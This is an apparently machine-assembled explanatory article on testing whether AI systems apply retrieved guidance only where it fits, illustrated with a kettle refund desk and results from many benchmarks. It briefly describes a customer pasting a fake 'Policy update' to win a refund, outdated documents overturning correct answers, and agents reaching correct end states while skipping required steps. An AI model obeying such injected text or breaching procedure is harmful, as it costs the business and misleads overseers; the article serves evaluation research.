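# Testing whether retrieved guidance fits the situation it is applied to

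## What it means to test whether guidance fits

Before they act, many AI systems look up *guidance*, meaning text on what to do. A customer-service program searches the company's policies, a hospital system consults a clinical guideline, and an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) opens a stored procedure or rereads notes from its earlier tasks. Most guidance holds only under certain conditions, so a system can find a genuine and current rule and still go wrong by applying it to a case it does not cover. In a test of fit, the tester gives the system guidance and a situation, then checks whether the system follows the guidance when it applies and disregards it when it does not.

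The subject has no settled name, though "applicability fidelity" would be a fair label. It also has no standard protocol. The tests come from researchers who work separately on document search, agents' stored procedures and memories, company policy, law and medicine.

### A refund desk

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to handle refunds under this rule: refund in full if the item is unopened and returned within 30 days, except clearance items. The rule has a *condition* (unopened, and within 30 days), an exception (clearance items) and an action (refund in full). *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow guidelines written for a particular business. Its rules have much the same structure, with one part for when the rule triggers and another for what to do.

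Four customers bring back the same model of kettle.

| Customer | Opened? | Days since purchase | Clearance? | Full refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | No | 12 | No | Yes |
| Owen | Yes | 12 | No | No |
| Petra | No | 41 | No | No |
| Samir | No | 12 | Yes | No |

Owen, Petra and Samir each differ from Ruth in one fact, and that fact alone rules out the refund. Their cases are *near misses*. Ruth's case and any one of theirs form a set of *paired cases*.

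Ordinary traffic would be a poor test here. If 90 customers in 100 are like Ruth, a system that refunds everybody without checking anything is right 90 times in 100, but it is right about only one of the four customers in the table. A system that refuses everybody would be right about three of those four. It therefore helps to score by pairs and give credit only when the system gets both cases in a pair right, so that neither of these systems scores anything.

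The tester can also keep the customer the same and change the rule. If the shop extends its window to 45 days, for example, Petra gets a refund. Diao and colleagues include updated guidelines for this purpose. In their opening example, revising the rules for matching products can reverse the verdict on whether two listings show the same product.

### How guidance reaches the model

A real shop may have hundreds of pages of policy, and including them all in every request to the model is slow and expensive. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches the documents and then generates its answer from what it finds.

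Software first cuts the documents into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a customer writes in, the same model turns the message into a vector *q*, and the software compares it with the vector *p* of every passage. The common measure is cosine similarity,

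sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The highest-scoring passages go into the model's prompt together with the customer's message.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the company's service by default splits files into passages of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), overlaps neighbouring passages by 400 tokens, and returns at most 10 results. The method does well in the guide's example, where the question is when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% on similarity of meaning, although it shares no keywords with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%.

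For questions of fact, closeness in meaning is often enough, since a passage on the right topic tends to contain the answer. For rules, *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) points out that whether a text is close in meaning to a case is a separate question from whether the case satisfies the rule's condition. If all four customers wrote that they want to return a kettle, the search would return the same refund passage to each of them with the same score. Adding the deciding fact may not help much, because messages about opened and unopened kettles are on the same topic, and the formula has no cutoff between day 30 and day 31.

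The search should return the refund passage in Owen's case, because the desk needs the rule to turn him down. The system would be wrong to then treat the passage's presence in its prompt as a reason to pay.

A rule can also apply to a case while sharing little of its wording. Sun and colleagues give an example from Wikipedia, which requires editors to write from a neutral point of view. For a sentence that calls Hamas a militant organisation, a similarity search retrieves passages on how to describe political movements. The rule that governs the sentence concerns disputed characterisations asserted in the encyclopedia's own voice, and it ranks low because it has few words in common with the sentence. Sun and colleagues expect this problem where cases are concrete and rules abstract, or where a document has many similar rules. They expect little of it where rules and cases use the same vocabulary,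 as with Python style rules and Python code.

Developers can do part of the check during the search. OpenAI lets them attach attributes such as a region or a date to each file and exclude files that do not match before ranking starts. This would keep one branch's policy away from another branch's customers if each file is labeled with its branch and the system has a record of which branch the customer used. It would not help with Owen, because file attributes cannot show whether he opened the box.

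### Where fit can fail

To get from the request to the refund, the system has to find the guidance, check whether the facts meet its condition, identify any exception, and carry out the action.

Retrieval can fail even when the search looks successful. If the shop keeps its clearance terms on a separate page, and Samir does not mention that his kettle came from the clearance shelf, the system may retrieve the rule without its exception. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this sort of difficulty. Its agents serve the customers of a fictional bank and must search 698 documents, of which an average task requires 18.6. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers put the required documents in the prompt, the best score was still 39.7%, so most tasks failed even when the model had the right documents.

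Scores have risen since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an undated ranking on the same banking tasks, lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%. Sierra, which developed the test, reports in its post *τ-knowledge* that leading models score above 80% in the test's older domains, including retail, where agents receive most of the procedures at the outset. The need to search may account for part of that difference, but the banking rules also depend more on one another.

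The next step is to check the condition. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how agents' memories go wrong, includes a risk similar to Owen's case, in which an agent remembers a seven-day no-questions return policy and extends it to used or damaged goods. In the scenario, a customer bought shoes five days ago, wore them outside briefly and scuffed them. The request is within the seven days, but the policy doesn't cover shoes in that state.

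Checking also requires true facts, which the customer's account may not supply. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures to agents that took customers at their word. In one task, the customer says that the bank has approved all the disputes, and many agents go ahead with the credits even though the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review. A refund agent that accepts Owen's assurance about the seal makes the same error.

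Sometimes the facts are clear but the wording of the condition is ambiguous, which is less of a problem with a condition such as a 30-day limit. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) bases its test cases on Amazon's real return policy, which requires items to be in "unused condition". It is unclear, for example, whether a customer has used a kettle after plugging it in once to check that the light came on. The researchers count several outcomes as defensible in every case, and the people they asked disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. Nobody can fairly mark one answer to such a case as the only correct one.

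Exceptions need a separate check because a system can verify a rule's whole condition and still be wrong to apply it. Samir's kettle is unopened and 12 days old, which meets the refund condition, but an exception may apply depending on how the shop sold it. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes a medical system that tracks a guideline's exclusions separately from the facts that trigger it. If the patient's record proves the trigger but leaves the exclusion unknown, the system still counts the guideline as matched. If the evidence on the exclusion conflicts, the system marks the guideline as unresolved. A refund system that treated unknown exceptions the same way would refund Samir whenever it had not looked up how the shop sold the kettle. Since the order record is one query away, a tester would want to see the system check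 it.

The last step is the action itself. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a retail case in which a customer returns a tablet and asks for the $989.70 to be refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original means of payment or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The customer had paid by gift card, but the agent promised a refund to the Mastercard. An agent can make this mistake even after correctly judging that the customer may return the item.

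### Agreement with the text, and success at the task

Two other properties are easier to measure than fit, and testers often measure them instead. One is whether the answer agrees with the retrieved text. *Ragas* (2023), a method for scoring RAG systems automatically, has a metric called faithfulness: an answer is faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved passages. A language model breaks the answer into statements and checks each one against the passages, and the score is the share that pass. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* has a similar measure under the name groundedness. (The same guide uses "fidelity" for the share of known good documents that a search returns, so that word already has another job.)

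Owen writes that he bought the kettle 12 days ago, tried it and did not like it. The system retrieves the right passage, replies that the shop refunds unopened items in full within 30 days, except clearance items, and pays him. The reply gets a perfect score for faithfulness because every claim in it is in the passage, but the rule does not apply to Owen because he opened the box. A strict grader might object if the reply also told Owen that he qualifies, since the passage alone does not support that. But the definition of faithfulness does not require comparing Owen's facts with the rule's condition. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* that judging whether a statement is supported is different from judging whether a rule applies, because a document can report a rule correctly and leave open whether it covers the task.

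A faithfulness score can also penalise a good answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, ran the Ragas metric on 20 responses labelled by hand. All 20 scored below the maximum, including five labelled clean. The metric counted anything absent from the supplied text as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and admissions that information was missing. The metric is meant to measure whether a response stays within its context, so the study does not call this a flaw. Still, a helpful reply to Petra would work out that she is 11 days late and perhaps suggest the manufacturer's warranty, and it could well score below the wrong reply to Owen.

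Legal researchers have found the same gap. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) is about tests that check whether the legal provisions models cite exist. A model can cite a real article for the wrong proposition, or a provision that was no longer valid at the relevant date. The paper says that this line of work, including its own first version, had defined both errors but measured neither. *True, Relevant, and Wrong*, from the database company Pinecone, makes the same point about customer service, using an invented toaster warranty as its example. It gives the missing question as "does this supported statement apply here?"

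The other common substitute is task success. Shi and colleagues, for example, compare the bank's database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. This measure is objective and easy to check, but a correct result does not show that the guidance produced it. Diao and colleagues ran a *no-guidance baseline*, a test with the guidance removed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 80.9% of their tasks correctly without the guidelines and 86.5% with them. General knowledge was evidently enough for most of the tasks, and the higher figure alone would have overstated how much the model relied on the guidelines.

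A failed task also doesn't prove that the guidance didn't fit. Ruth may be due a refund, for example, even if the payment bounces. *The TripleA Principle* (2026), a proposal for making stored knowledge usable, defines knowledge as applicable when the known conditions for using it hold in the current context, and adds that this doesn't guarantee the outcome.

A successful outcome can also hide skipped steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for an agent that reaches the correct end state while violating mandatory constraints. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports milder breaches of procedure in runs with perfect outcome scores. In 11 instances, for example, an agent did a calculation in its text when its instructions required a calculator tool. At the refund desk, an agent that pays Ruth without checking the date of purchase leaves the shop's records the same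 as a careful agent would, and the difference shows only when Petra comes in.

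## Kinds of mismatch and how they are counted

Before a tester can mark a refund right or wrong, there has to be a definition of when a rule applies. Sun and colleagues give one for use in search. They treat a policy document *D* as a set of rules *R(D)*, in which each rule *r* has a condition, cond(*r*), and an action. For an input *x*, such as a customer's request together with the order record, the rules that a system should retrieve are

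R\*(x; D) = { r ∈ R(D) | cond(r) holds for x }.

The system should pick every rule whose condition the case satisfies, and no others. It should pick the refund rule for Ruth, but not for Owen, who opened the box, or Petra, who came on day 41. If the shop wants the system to have a basis for refusing Owen, it has to write a separate refusal rule with its own condition (the customer opened the item).

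A program cannot determine this set directly from the text, so Sun and colleagues approximate it by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about each rule separately: does the input satisfy the rule's condition? They hide the rule's action from the model, because a model that sees the action tends to pick rules that look useful even when their conditions do not hold.

### What the definition leaves out

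The formula has no place for exceptions, so the refund rule enters Samir's set even though his kettle was a clearance item. One fix is to write the exception into the condition. Another is to say that a rule applies only when its condition holds and no exception defeats it. In principle both give the same result, but the second makes it easier for a tester to see whether the system checked the exception at all. Sun and colleagues do account for exceptions outside their formula. Their instructions for extracting rules forbid separating an exception from the rule it qualifies. In their test on the contract rules of the NBA, the American basketball league, each rule also has a list of cases it does not apply to, and the rule is excluded if the situation matches that list.

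The formula also does not account for conflicts between rules. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a refund policy to show how rules can play different roles. Items are refundable within 7 days, opened items are not refundable, and defective items are still refundable. If a customer returns an opened, leaking kettle on day 3, all three conditions hold, so the formula returns all three rules without ranking them. Sun and colleagues flag conflicting rules when they build the rule set, but flagging a conflict does not determine which rule prevails. Yu and colleagues therefore write test rules with marked roles, including exceptions, conflicts and "ironclad" rules that others cannot override. Each of their 96 scenarios requires five rules. The best of 11 models earned about half the available marks.

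Finally, the formula assumes that a condition either holds or does not. That works for a 30-day limit but not for a requirement that an item be in "unused condition". Sun and colleagues tell their model to answer no in borderline cases, which produces a definite answer but doesn't make the condition clearer. They also say their method is less suited to implicit or ambiguous guidance. A past refund decision may have no written condition, in which case someone has to compare its facts with those of the new case, as lawyers do with precedents.

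### Seven mismatches at the refund desk

| Mismatch | Example | What the system has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A condition fails | The system refunds Owen, who opened the box | The facts of the case |
| An exception is overlooked | The system refunds Samir, whose kettle was a clearance item | The exceptions, and the facts they depend on |
| The guidance is out of date | The shop has cut its window to 14 days, but the system uses the old page and pays a customer on day 20 | When the rule was in force |
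| It comes from the wrong authority or jurisdiction | The system applies the Dublin branch's policy to a kettle from the Leeds branch | Who issued the rule, and for where |
| It was written for a different population | Staff developed a procedure for spotting dishonest returns on online orders, and the system uses it on people at the counter | Whether the difference between the groups matters |
| The wording is too broad | A staff note says to refund any kettle within 30 days, and the system pays Owen | What the rule was meant to cover |
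| The guidance applies but the system misses it | The system refuses Ruth | Whether a rule supports the request |

In Owen's and Samir's cases, carefully comparing the facts with the full rule is enough. This comparison doesn't help with an old page, a page from another branch or a careless staff note, because the customer may meet the written condition exactly. The system then needs information about the guidance itself that isn't in the condition.

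Models can get even the more straightforward comparison wrong when they can see the text. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests 28 language models on current Australian clinical policy, has one item that depends on a clause with the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Eleven models chose the right answer from a list without seeing the clause, and only 15 did so when they had it. The other 13 all chose the answer that no exception applies, so a lack of text does not explain their error. One item cannot give a general rate.

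Outdated guidance is a particularly effective distractor. *TimelyRAG* (2026) builds test documents in successive versions that share most of their content, which gives a similarity search little basis for choosing between them. In one example, an early version allows refund requests within 30 days of purchase and a later amendment cuts this to 14. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents' memory systems, examines an organisation's own revoked policies, which pass every check of origin because the organisation did write them. A check of "retrieval-time validity", meaning whether the record is still current when the system reads it, would catch them.

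In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official sources used to support one answer and now support another. They took the questions that a model answered correctly on its own and counted how often an outdated document made it answer wrongly. The rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model, and it rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the model to follow the document. Both are older open models, but a single outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that the newer GPT-5.5 had got right.

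For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the question and the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The guidance was still valid on one date and had lapsed by the other. Changing the date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Without that statement, a model would have had to know from elsewhere that the guidance had changed, so the poor result is not simply a failure of reasoning. A shop that keeps old pages in its search index would benefit from adding an end date to each.

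A mismatch in authority can also be deliberate, rather than a mix-up between branches. For example, a customer could paste in a paragraph headed "Policy update" that says opened goods can be refunded. The paragraph is on the right topic and its condition fits the case, but customers cannot change the shop's policy. *TrustJev* (2026) deals with decisions like this, where a model has to use the facts in a text without obeying any instructions in it.

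Guidance that is worded too broadly can mislead the tester as well as the system. The *scope* of a piece of guidance is the set of situations in which it is warranted, and its written condition can be wider than that. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, the careless staff note applies to Owen, so a tester who used the note as the standard would wrongly mark his refund as correct. Notes that agents write for themselves are often too broad as well, since a single task rarely shows when a lesson stops applying.

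*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) gives some idea of how much wording matters. Beno's company makes software that checks coding agents' actions against rules, such as one on permanently deleting data, and stops the dangerous ones. With one-sentence rules, eight leading models caught 85–90% of the hazards but also interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples and counterexamples to each rule, one of the models, Jev 1.14, interrupted 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%, and caught 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%. The test actions were synthetic, but the result suggests that clearer boundaries can reduce false and missed applications at the same time.

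Missed applications are easy to overlook in practice. If the system refuses Ruth, no money leaves the shop, and its records may contain only a polite message. Sun and colleagues' instruction to answer no in doubtful cases protects against false applications but leads to more missed ones.

### Guidance from a different population

Medicine has a well-developed method for deciding whether findings about one group apply to another. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is, from high to very low. One reason to lower the rating is *indirectness*. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2011) list four forms of it in *GRADE guidelines*: the patients, the treatment or the outcome may differ from those of interest, or the evidence may lack a head-to-head comparison of the two treatments. They note that people often use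 "applicability" for differences between patients.

Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, organise the comparison around population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Guideline writers state their question in those terms, then compare it with the studies as the investigators carried them out, which may differ from how they planned them. For each substantial difference, the writers judge how likely it is to change the size of the effect. If a change is likely, they lower the certainty of the evidence by one level, or occasionally two.

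Guyatt and colleagues say that differences in population, such as trial patients being older than the target group or having other illnesses, seldom alter the relative effect of a treatment, so they rarely justify a lower rating. They consider a lower rating more likely when the treatment differs, and even more likely when the trial used a poor comparator. It is most likely when the outcome differs, because trials often measure a substitute such as bone density when patients care about fractures.

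Differences in population do sometimes change a recommendation. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to. There were no trials in patients with the new variant, but laboratory tests showed that the antibodies bound to it much more weakly. The guideline panel concluded that the old trials were very indirect evidence and issued strong recommendations against the treatments.

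Whether evidence is direct also depends on who is asking. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to colonoscopy screening reduced the relative risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, although many of those invited did not attend. This is direct evidence for a health ministry deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient who wants to know what attending would do. In an analysis of the Norwegian participants, the estimated reduction for those who attend was 45%, though with more risk of bias.

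The same reasoning applies at the refund desk. Customers at the counter differ from online customers, but the tester has to decide whether the signs of a dishonest return differ too. For example, a delivery address that does not match the payment card means nothing at the counter, while a serial number that does not match the receipt is probably a useful sign in both places. A tester who counted every difference in population as a mismatch would mark down systems for using guidance that still applies. Guyatt and colleagues say guideline panels make a similar mistake when they conclude that there is no evidence for treating children, even though studies of adults could inform the decision.

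GRADE users rate the evidence behind a recommendation, not whether it fits a particular patient. A recommendation with excellent evidence can still be wrong for a patient who does not meet its condition.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a test contains 200 pairs of one case and one rule, and the rule applies in 40 of them. The system acts on the rule in 50 pairs, correctly in 32.

| | Rule applies | Rule does not apply | Total |
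|---|---|---|---|
| System acts on the rule | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| System does not act on it | 8 | 142 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The 18 are false applications and the 8 are missed applications. Five measures follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of the system's actions that were right: 32/50 = 64%.
- Recall is the share of applicable rules that it acted on: 32/40 = 80%.
- The false-application rate is the share of inapplicable rules that it acted on: 18/160 = 11.25%.
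- Youden's J, a statistic from 1950, is recall minus the false-application rate: 0.80 − 0.1125 ≈ 0.69.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (32 + 142)/200 = 87%.

The accuracy looks less impressive next to the 80% accuracy of a system that never applies any rule. Such a system is right in all 160 combinations where the rule does not apply. Its recall and false-application rate are both zero, so its J is 0. A system that always applies the rule also has a J of 0, since both rates are 100%.

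Published tests can have this weakness. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a study of a system for policy decisions, includes 150 test cases about conflicts between policies, and the reference answer to every one is "needs review". A program that always gave that answer would get full marks on these cases and would be right in 272 of the test's 600 cases overall (45%). The paper acknowledges that the conflict cases do little to separate good decisions from bad ones and treats them mainly as a check on whether the system passes conflicts to a person.

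J has the advantage, as Beno notes, of not depending directly on how common applicable rules are. Suppose the tester increases the number of combinations in which the rule does not apply from 160 to 1,600, and the system's error rates stay the same. The system now makes 180 false applications alongside its 32 correct ones. J is still 0.69, but precision has dropped from 64% to 15%. J is therefore better for comparing tests with different mixes of cases. A shop needs precision to know what share of its refunds are mistakes, provided that the test has the same mix of cases as the shop's real traffic.

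J depends on how hard the inapplicable cases are. Of the original 160, 140 might pair the refund rule with questions about opening hours, and only 20 might be near misses like Owen's. If all 18 false applications fall among the near misses, the false-application rate for those cases is 90%, and their J is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. A tester who reported only the overall J of 0.69 would hide how poorly the system distinguishes cases like Owen's from cases like Ruth's. Beno's test includes deliberate look-alikes for this reason, such as a trial run of a deletion command that deletes nothing.

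The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per rule or per action. Before Beno added examples, Jev 1.14 had a false-positive rate of only 2.49% across individual rules. But the software checked each action against 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt the agent, so it interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions.

J also gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not suit the user. A shop might prefer a few undeserved refunds to many angry customers. A hospital might consider a missed exception far worse than an unnecessary referral. Reporting recall and the false-application rate separately lets readers apply their own weights.

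### Paired cases

Paired cases show more directly than an average whether a system responds to the fact that decides each case. A system that always applies the rule gets half of the single cases right but none of the pairs, as in the kettle example. A system that tosses a coin for each case would also get about half of the single cases right, but about a quarter of the pairs, so a pair score of 25% is no better than chance.

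The pair score has a simple relation to J. When the tester calculates both from the same pairs,

pair score = J + share of pairs answered exactly backwards,

where a backwards answer refunds Owen and refuses Ruth. Take 40 pairs in which the system rightly pays 32 customers and wrongly pays 12, so that J is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If each wrong payment falls in a pair whose other customer also got paid, no pair is backwards and the pair score is 50%. The system treated both customers alike in those 12 pairs, which suggests that it ignored the deciding fact. If 8 of the wrong payments fall in pairs where the system refused the rightful customer, the pair score is 70%, and the tester should look for a different fault, such as a condition that the system reads the wrong way round.

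Ahmed and colleagues use both kinds of measure on their 50 dated reversals. For a pair score, they count the reversals where the model gives the old answer on the early date and the new one on the late date. They also compute J, under another name, by subtracting the rate of old answers after the guidance lapsed from the rate while it was valid.

The method is older than language models. Linguists use minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound, to show that the sound changes meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the idea into a general way to test language software. They worried that ordinary test sets have gaps that let a program do well with a crude shortcut, so they took existing test items and made small edits that usually change the right answer. An item's edited versions form its *contrast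 set*, and a program gets credit for consistency only if it answers the original and all the edited versions correctly.

Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. In one task, a program had to classify a sentence as true or false of two photographs. It scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, but got only 30.1% of the complete sets right. Some of that last drop occurs because a set held about three items on average, and one error makes the whole set count as wrong. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of similar size. The edited items were not much harder for people. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points.

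Gardner and colleagues' clearest example of a shortcut comes from grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong with "ate", whereas in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong with "spaghetti". A program for analysing sentences got 64.7% of such originals right and 46.0% of the edited versions, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 30%. They concluded that the program mostly relied on the words before "with" and largely ignored the words after it. A refund system that decides from the word "kettle" and ignores the seal would show the same pattern.

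The systems in that study are long out of date, but its advice on building test items still holds. The people who write the edits should know the subject well, avoid tailoring the edits to a particular model's mistakes, and label each edit by the kind of change it makes. At the refund desk, one edit might break the seal, another might move the kettle to the clearance shelf, and a third might replace the policy with last year's version. Labeling these edits would give a separate pair score for each kind of mismatch. For most of the datasets, an edit took only one to three minutes.

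Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can show that a system fails but cannot confirm that it succeeds. A system that passes every pair about opened boxes may still ignore clearance labels or fail on a description of an opened box that the pairs didn't include.

Recent tests extend the method to requests and policies. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) used language models to write pairs of recommendation requests, one sound and the other differing only in a faulty premise. In one example, the user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue has no information on type size. Eleven models noticed the faulty premise in 51.5% of cases on average. The sound requests are useful because a model that objected to everything would score well on detection rate alone.

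*TrustJev* combines edits that should change the decision with edits that should not, and requires correct answers to both halves of each pair. In the early experiments, models were good at recognising which text had authority but weaker at responding to changed facts. The paper uses both kinds of edit because a model that gives an unchanged answer may have followed the policy or may have neglected the evidence. For the refund desk, a tester could rewrite Ruth's "unopened" as "I haven't opened it". A system that refuses any request containing the word "opened" would pass the pair with Owen and fail this one.

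Mistakes in the reference answers do more harm under pair scoring, since one wrong answer spoils a whole pair. If 5% of the answers are wrong and the errors are independent, almost 10% of the pairs are affected.

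## Testing whether the applicable rule is retrieved

A refund system cannot apply a rule that its search fails to find. One way to test the search is to label the rules that apply to each case and compare them with the rules retrieved. It takes less work to swap in a different search, keep the rest of the system the same and check whether the final answers improve. Sun and colleagues did this to test a search that selects rules by their conditions.

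### From a document to matched rules

Task-Aligned Retrieval first turns a policy document into a list of rules, which it has to do only once. A language model copies out every passage that requires, forbids, recommends or permits something. It splits these passages until each piece has one condition and one action, then rewrites both parts in concrete terms. For example, "the text is biased" is too vague to check, so the model changes the condition to whether the sentence contains an evaluative description in the author's own voice, without attribution. It changes "make the text neutral" to an instruction to replace the description with a neutral term, or to attribute it to a source if the sentence names one. The model also merges duplicates, and an ordinary program discards any rule whose supporting text it cannot find in the document.

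A language model acting as the *matcher* checks each case against the condition of every rule in turn. Sun and colleagues use a separate request for each rule because they expect a model that judges a long list at once to pay less attention to each rule and to let one rule influence its judgment of another. The drawback is the number of requests. Checking the 107 sentences in their test against all 119 rules drawn from Wikipedia's neutrality policy takes more than 12,700.

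Finally, an *executor* model does the task. It receives the case and the actions of the matched rules, but not their conditions, so that it cannot choose among the rules again. At the refund desk, the matcher would check whether Ruth's kettle is unopened, within 30 days and not from the clearance shelf, and the executor would receive only the case and the action "refund in full". If the matcher wrongly selected this rule for Owen, the executor would lack the conditions it needs to catch the mistake.

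### Hiding the action

The matcher receives a rule's name, condition and topic labels, but not its action, because an appealing action might bias the match. For example, "Refund in full" looks helpful when a customer is unhappy with an opened kettle, so the model might match the rule even though it requires an unopened box. Asking only whether the box is unopened gives the model less reason to make this mistake.

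This is plausible, but Sun and colleagues never tested it by itself. That would require running the same matcher with the same question, once with the actions visible and once without. They also didn't hide the actions completely in every test. For basketball contracts, the matcher's input also included what each rule requires and how to check for a violation, which is close to including the action.

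### Results in three domains

For the first test, Sun and colleagues collected 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as breaching the neutrality policy. The executor had to rewrite each sentence, and a model judge decided whether the rewrite fixed the fault the editor had described. The second test used 164 short programming problems, and the program pylint scored how well the answers followed PEP 8, Python's style guide. The third used 156 problems from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) about whether signings and trades are legal under the NBA's contract rules. To get credit for an illegal deal, the model had to name the offending transaction and the team responsible.

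These are the results with DeepSeek-V4 as both matcher and executor. The similarity search returned 5, 10, 15 or 20 passages, and the table gives its best score in each test.

| What the executor received | Wikipedia sentences fixed | Code style (maximum 10) | Basketball problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 32.7% | 9.12 | 42.9% |
| Best similarity search | 60.8% | 9.21 | 43.6% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 9.32 | 39.7% |
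| Matched rules only | 68.2% | 9.36 | 44.2% |

On Wikipedia, matching fixed 73 sentences, against 65 for the best similarity search and 68 when the executor had every rule. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, the figures were 69, 63 and 67. The order is the same, but the lead over simply supplying all the rules is five sentences with one model and two with the other. Matching did need far less text, with an average of 21 rules instead of 131. (It is unclear why the all-rules condition had 131 rules when the extraction ended with 119.)

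Some of the extra fixes may come from heavier editing. The judge also rated how well each rewrite preserved the facts, and matching scored 4.13 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the best similarity search.

Because a model had done the grading, Sun and colleagues asked two students to rate rewrites of the first 40 sentences without knowing which system had written them. The students accepted about 92% of the rewrites based on matched rules, 85% of those based on all the rules and 65% of those based on a similarity search. Only the advantage of matched rules over similarity search was statistically significant.

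The gains on code style were small. Matching beat the best similarity search by 0.15 points and the full rule list by 0.04. DeepSeek-V4 scored 9.12 with no rules, so it had little room to improve. Qwen3-30B rose from 8.26 with no rules to 9.27 with matched rules, compared with 8.85 with the best similarity search, but the full list did almost as well, at 9.23.

In the basketball test, 69 problems were correct with matching, 68 with the best similarity search and 67 with no rules. The differences between matching and no rules were larger when the problems were grouped by number of transactions. On the 61 problems with a single transaction, matching got 40 right, against 33 with no rules. On the 69 problems with two interacting transactions, matching got 25 right, against 30 with no rules.

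Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results on harder problems to the need to combine several rules, which a better search cannot do for the model. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a lower score than with no rules. The executor was told to use only the material supplied, so the matcher may have lowered the score by leaving out a rule the executor needed. The gap is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

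They add that the method helps little when a rule set is short enough to fit comfortably in the prompt. The refund desk's single rule is one example. A shop with hundreds of pages of policy could gain more, but it would also pay for many more requests.

### Isolating the effect of the matching question

Task-Aligned Retrieval differs from ordinary search both in what it retrieves (rules instead of passages) and in how it chooses them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Sun and colleagues ran all four combinations on the Wikipedia sentences, using Qwen3-30B. The table shows the share of sentences each combination fixed.

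| | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by condition |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of the policy | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| Extracted rules | 54.2% | 64.5% |

Choosing by condition instead of similarity added 6.5 points with passages and 10.3 points with rules. Switching from passages to rules added only 0.9 points when the system chose by similarity and 4.7 points when it chose by condition. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from how the system chooses.

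The comparison may understate how well similarity search can do. The 53.3% comes from a search that returned 20 passages, the worst of the four settings for this model. With 15 passages, similarity search fixed 58.9% of the sentences, just one sentence fewer than choosing passages by condition. In the bottom row, the matcher gave the model an average of 32.6 rules, while the similarity search returned only 21. The model scored 62.6% with all the rules, so longer lists evidently did it little harm, and a similarity search that returned 33 rules might have narrowed the gap.

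A second control, this time with DeepSeek-V4, kept the model judge but asked it whether each rule was relevant, rather than whether the sentence met the rule's condition. A rule counted as relevant if it was plausibly useful, whether or not its condition held. The judge selected 34 rules per sentence on average instead of 22, and the share of sentences fixed fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, about the same as with all the rules. Replacing a similarity formula with a language model is therefore not enough to produce the full gain.

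But the judge in this control also saw each rule's action. The 4.6-point drop could come from the looser question, the visible action or both. Another run that showed the action but asked about the condition would have separated the two effects.

The wording of the rules mattered about as much. When Sun and colleagues skipped the step that rewrites conditions and actions in concrete terms, the Wikipedia score also fell to 63.6%. In the basketball test, this time with Qwen3-30B, skipping it raised the number of matched rules from 14 to 34 and cut accuracy from 35.9% to 29.2%. Conditions such as "when the contract is sufficiently large" stayed in the list and were too vague for the matcher to reject reliably.

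### Good answers from the wrong rules

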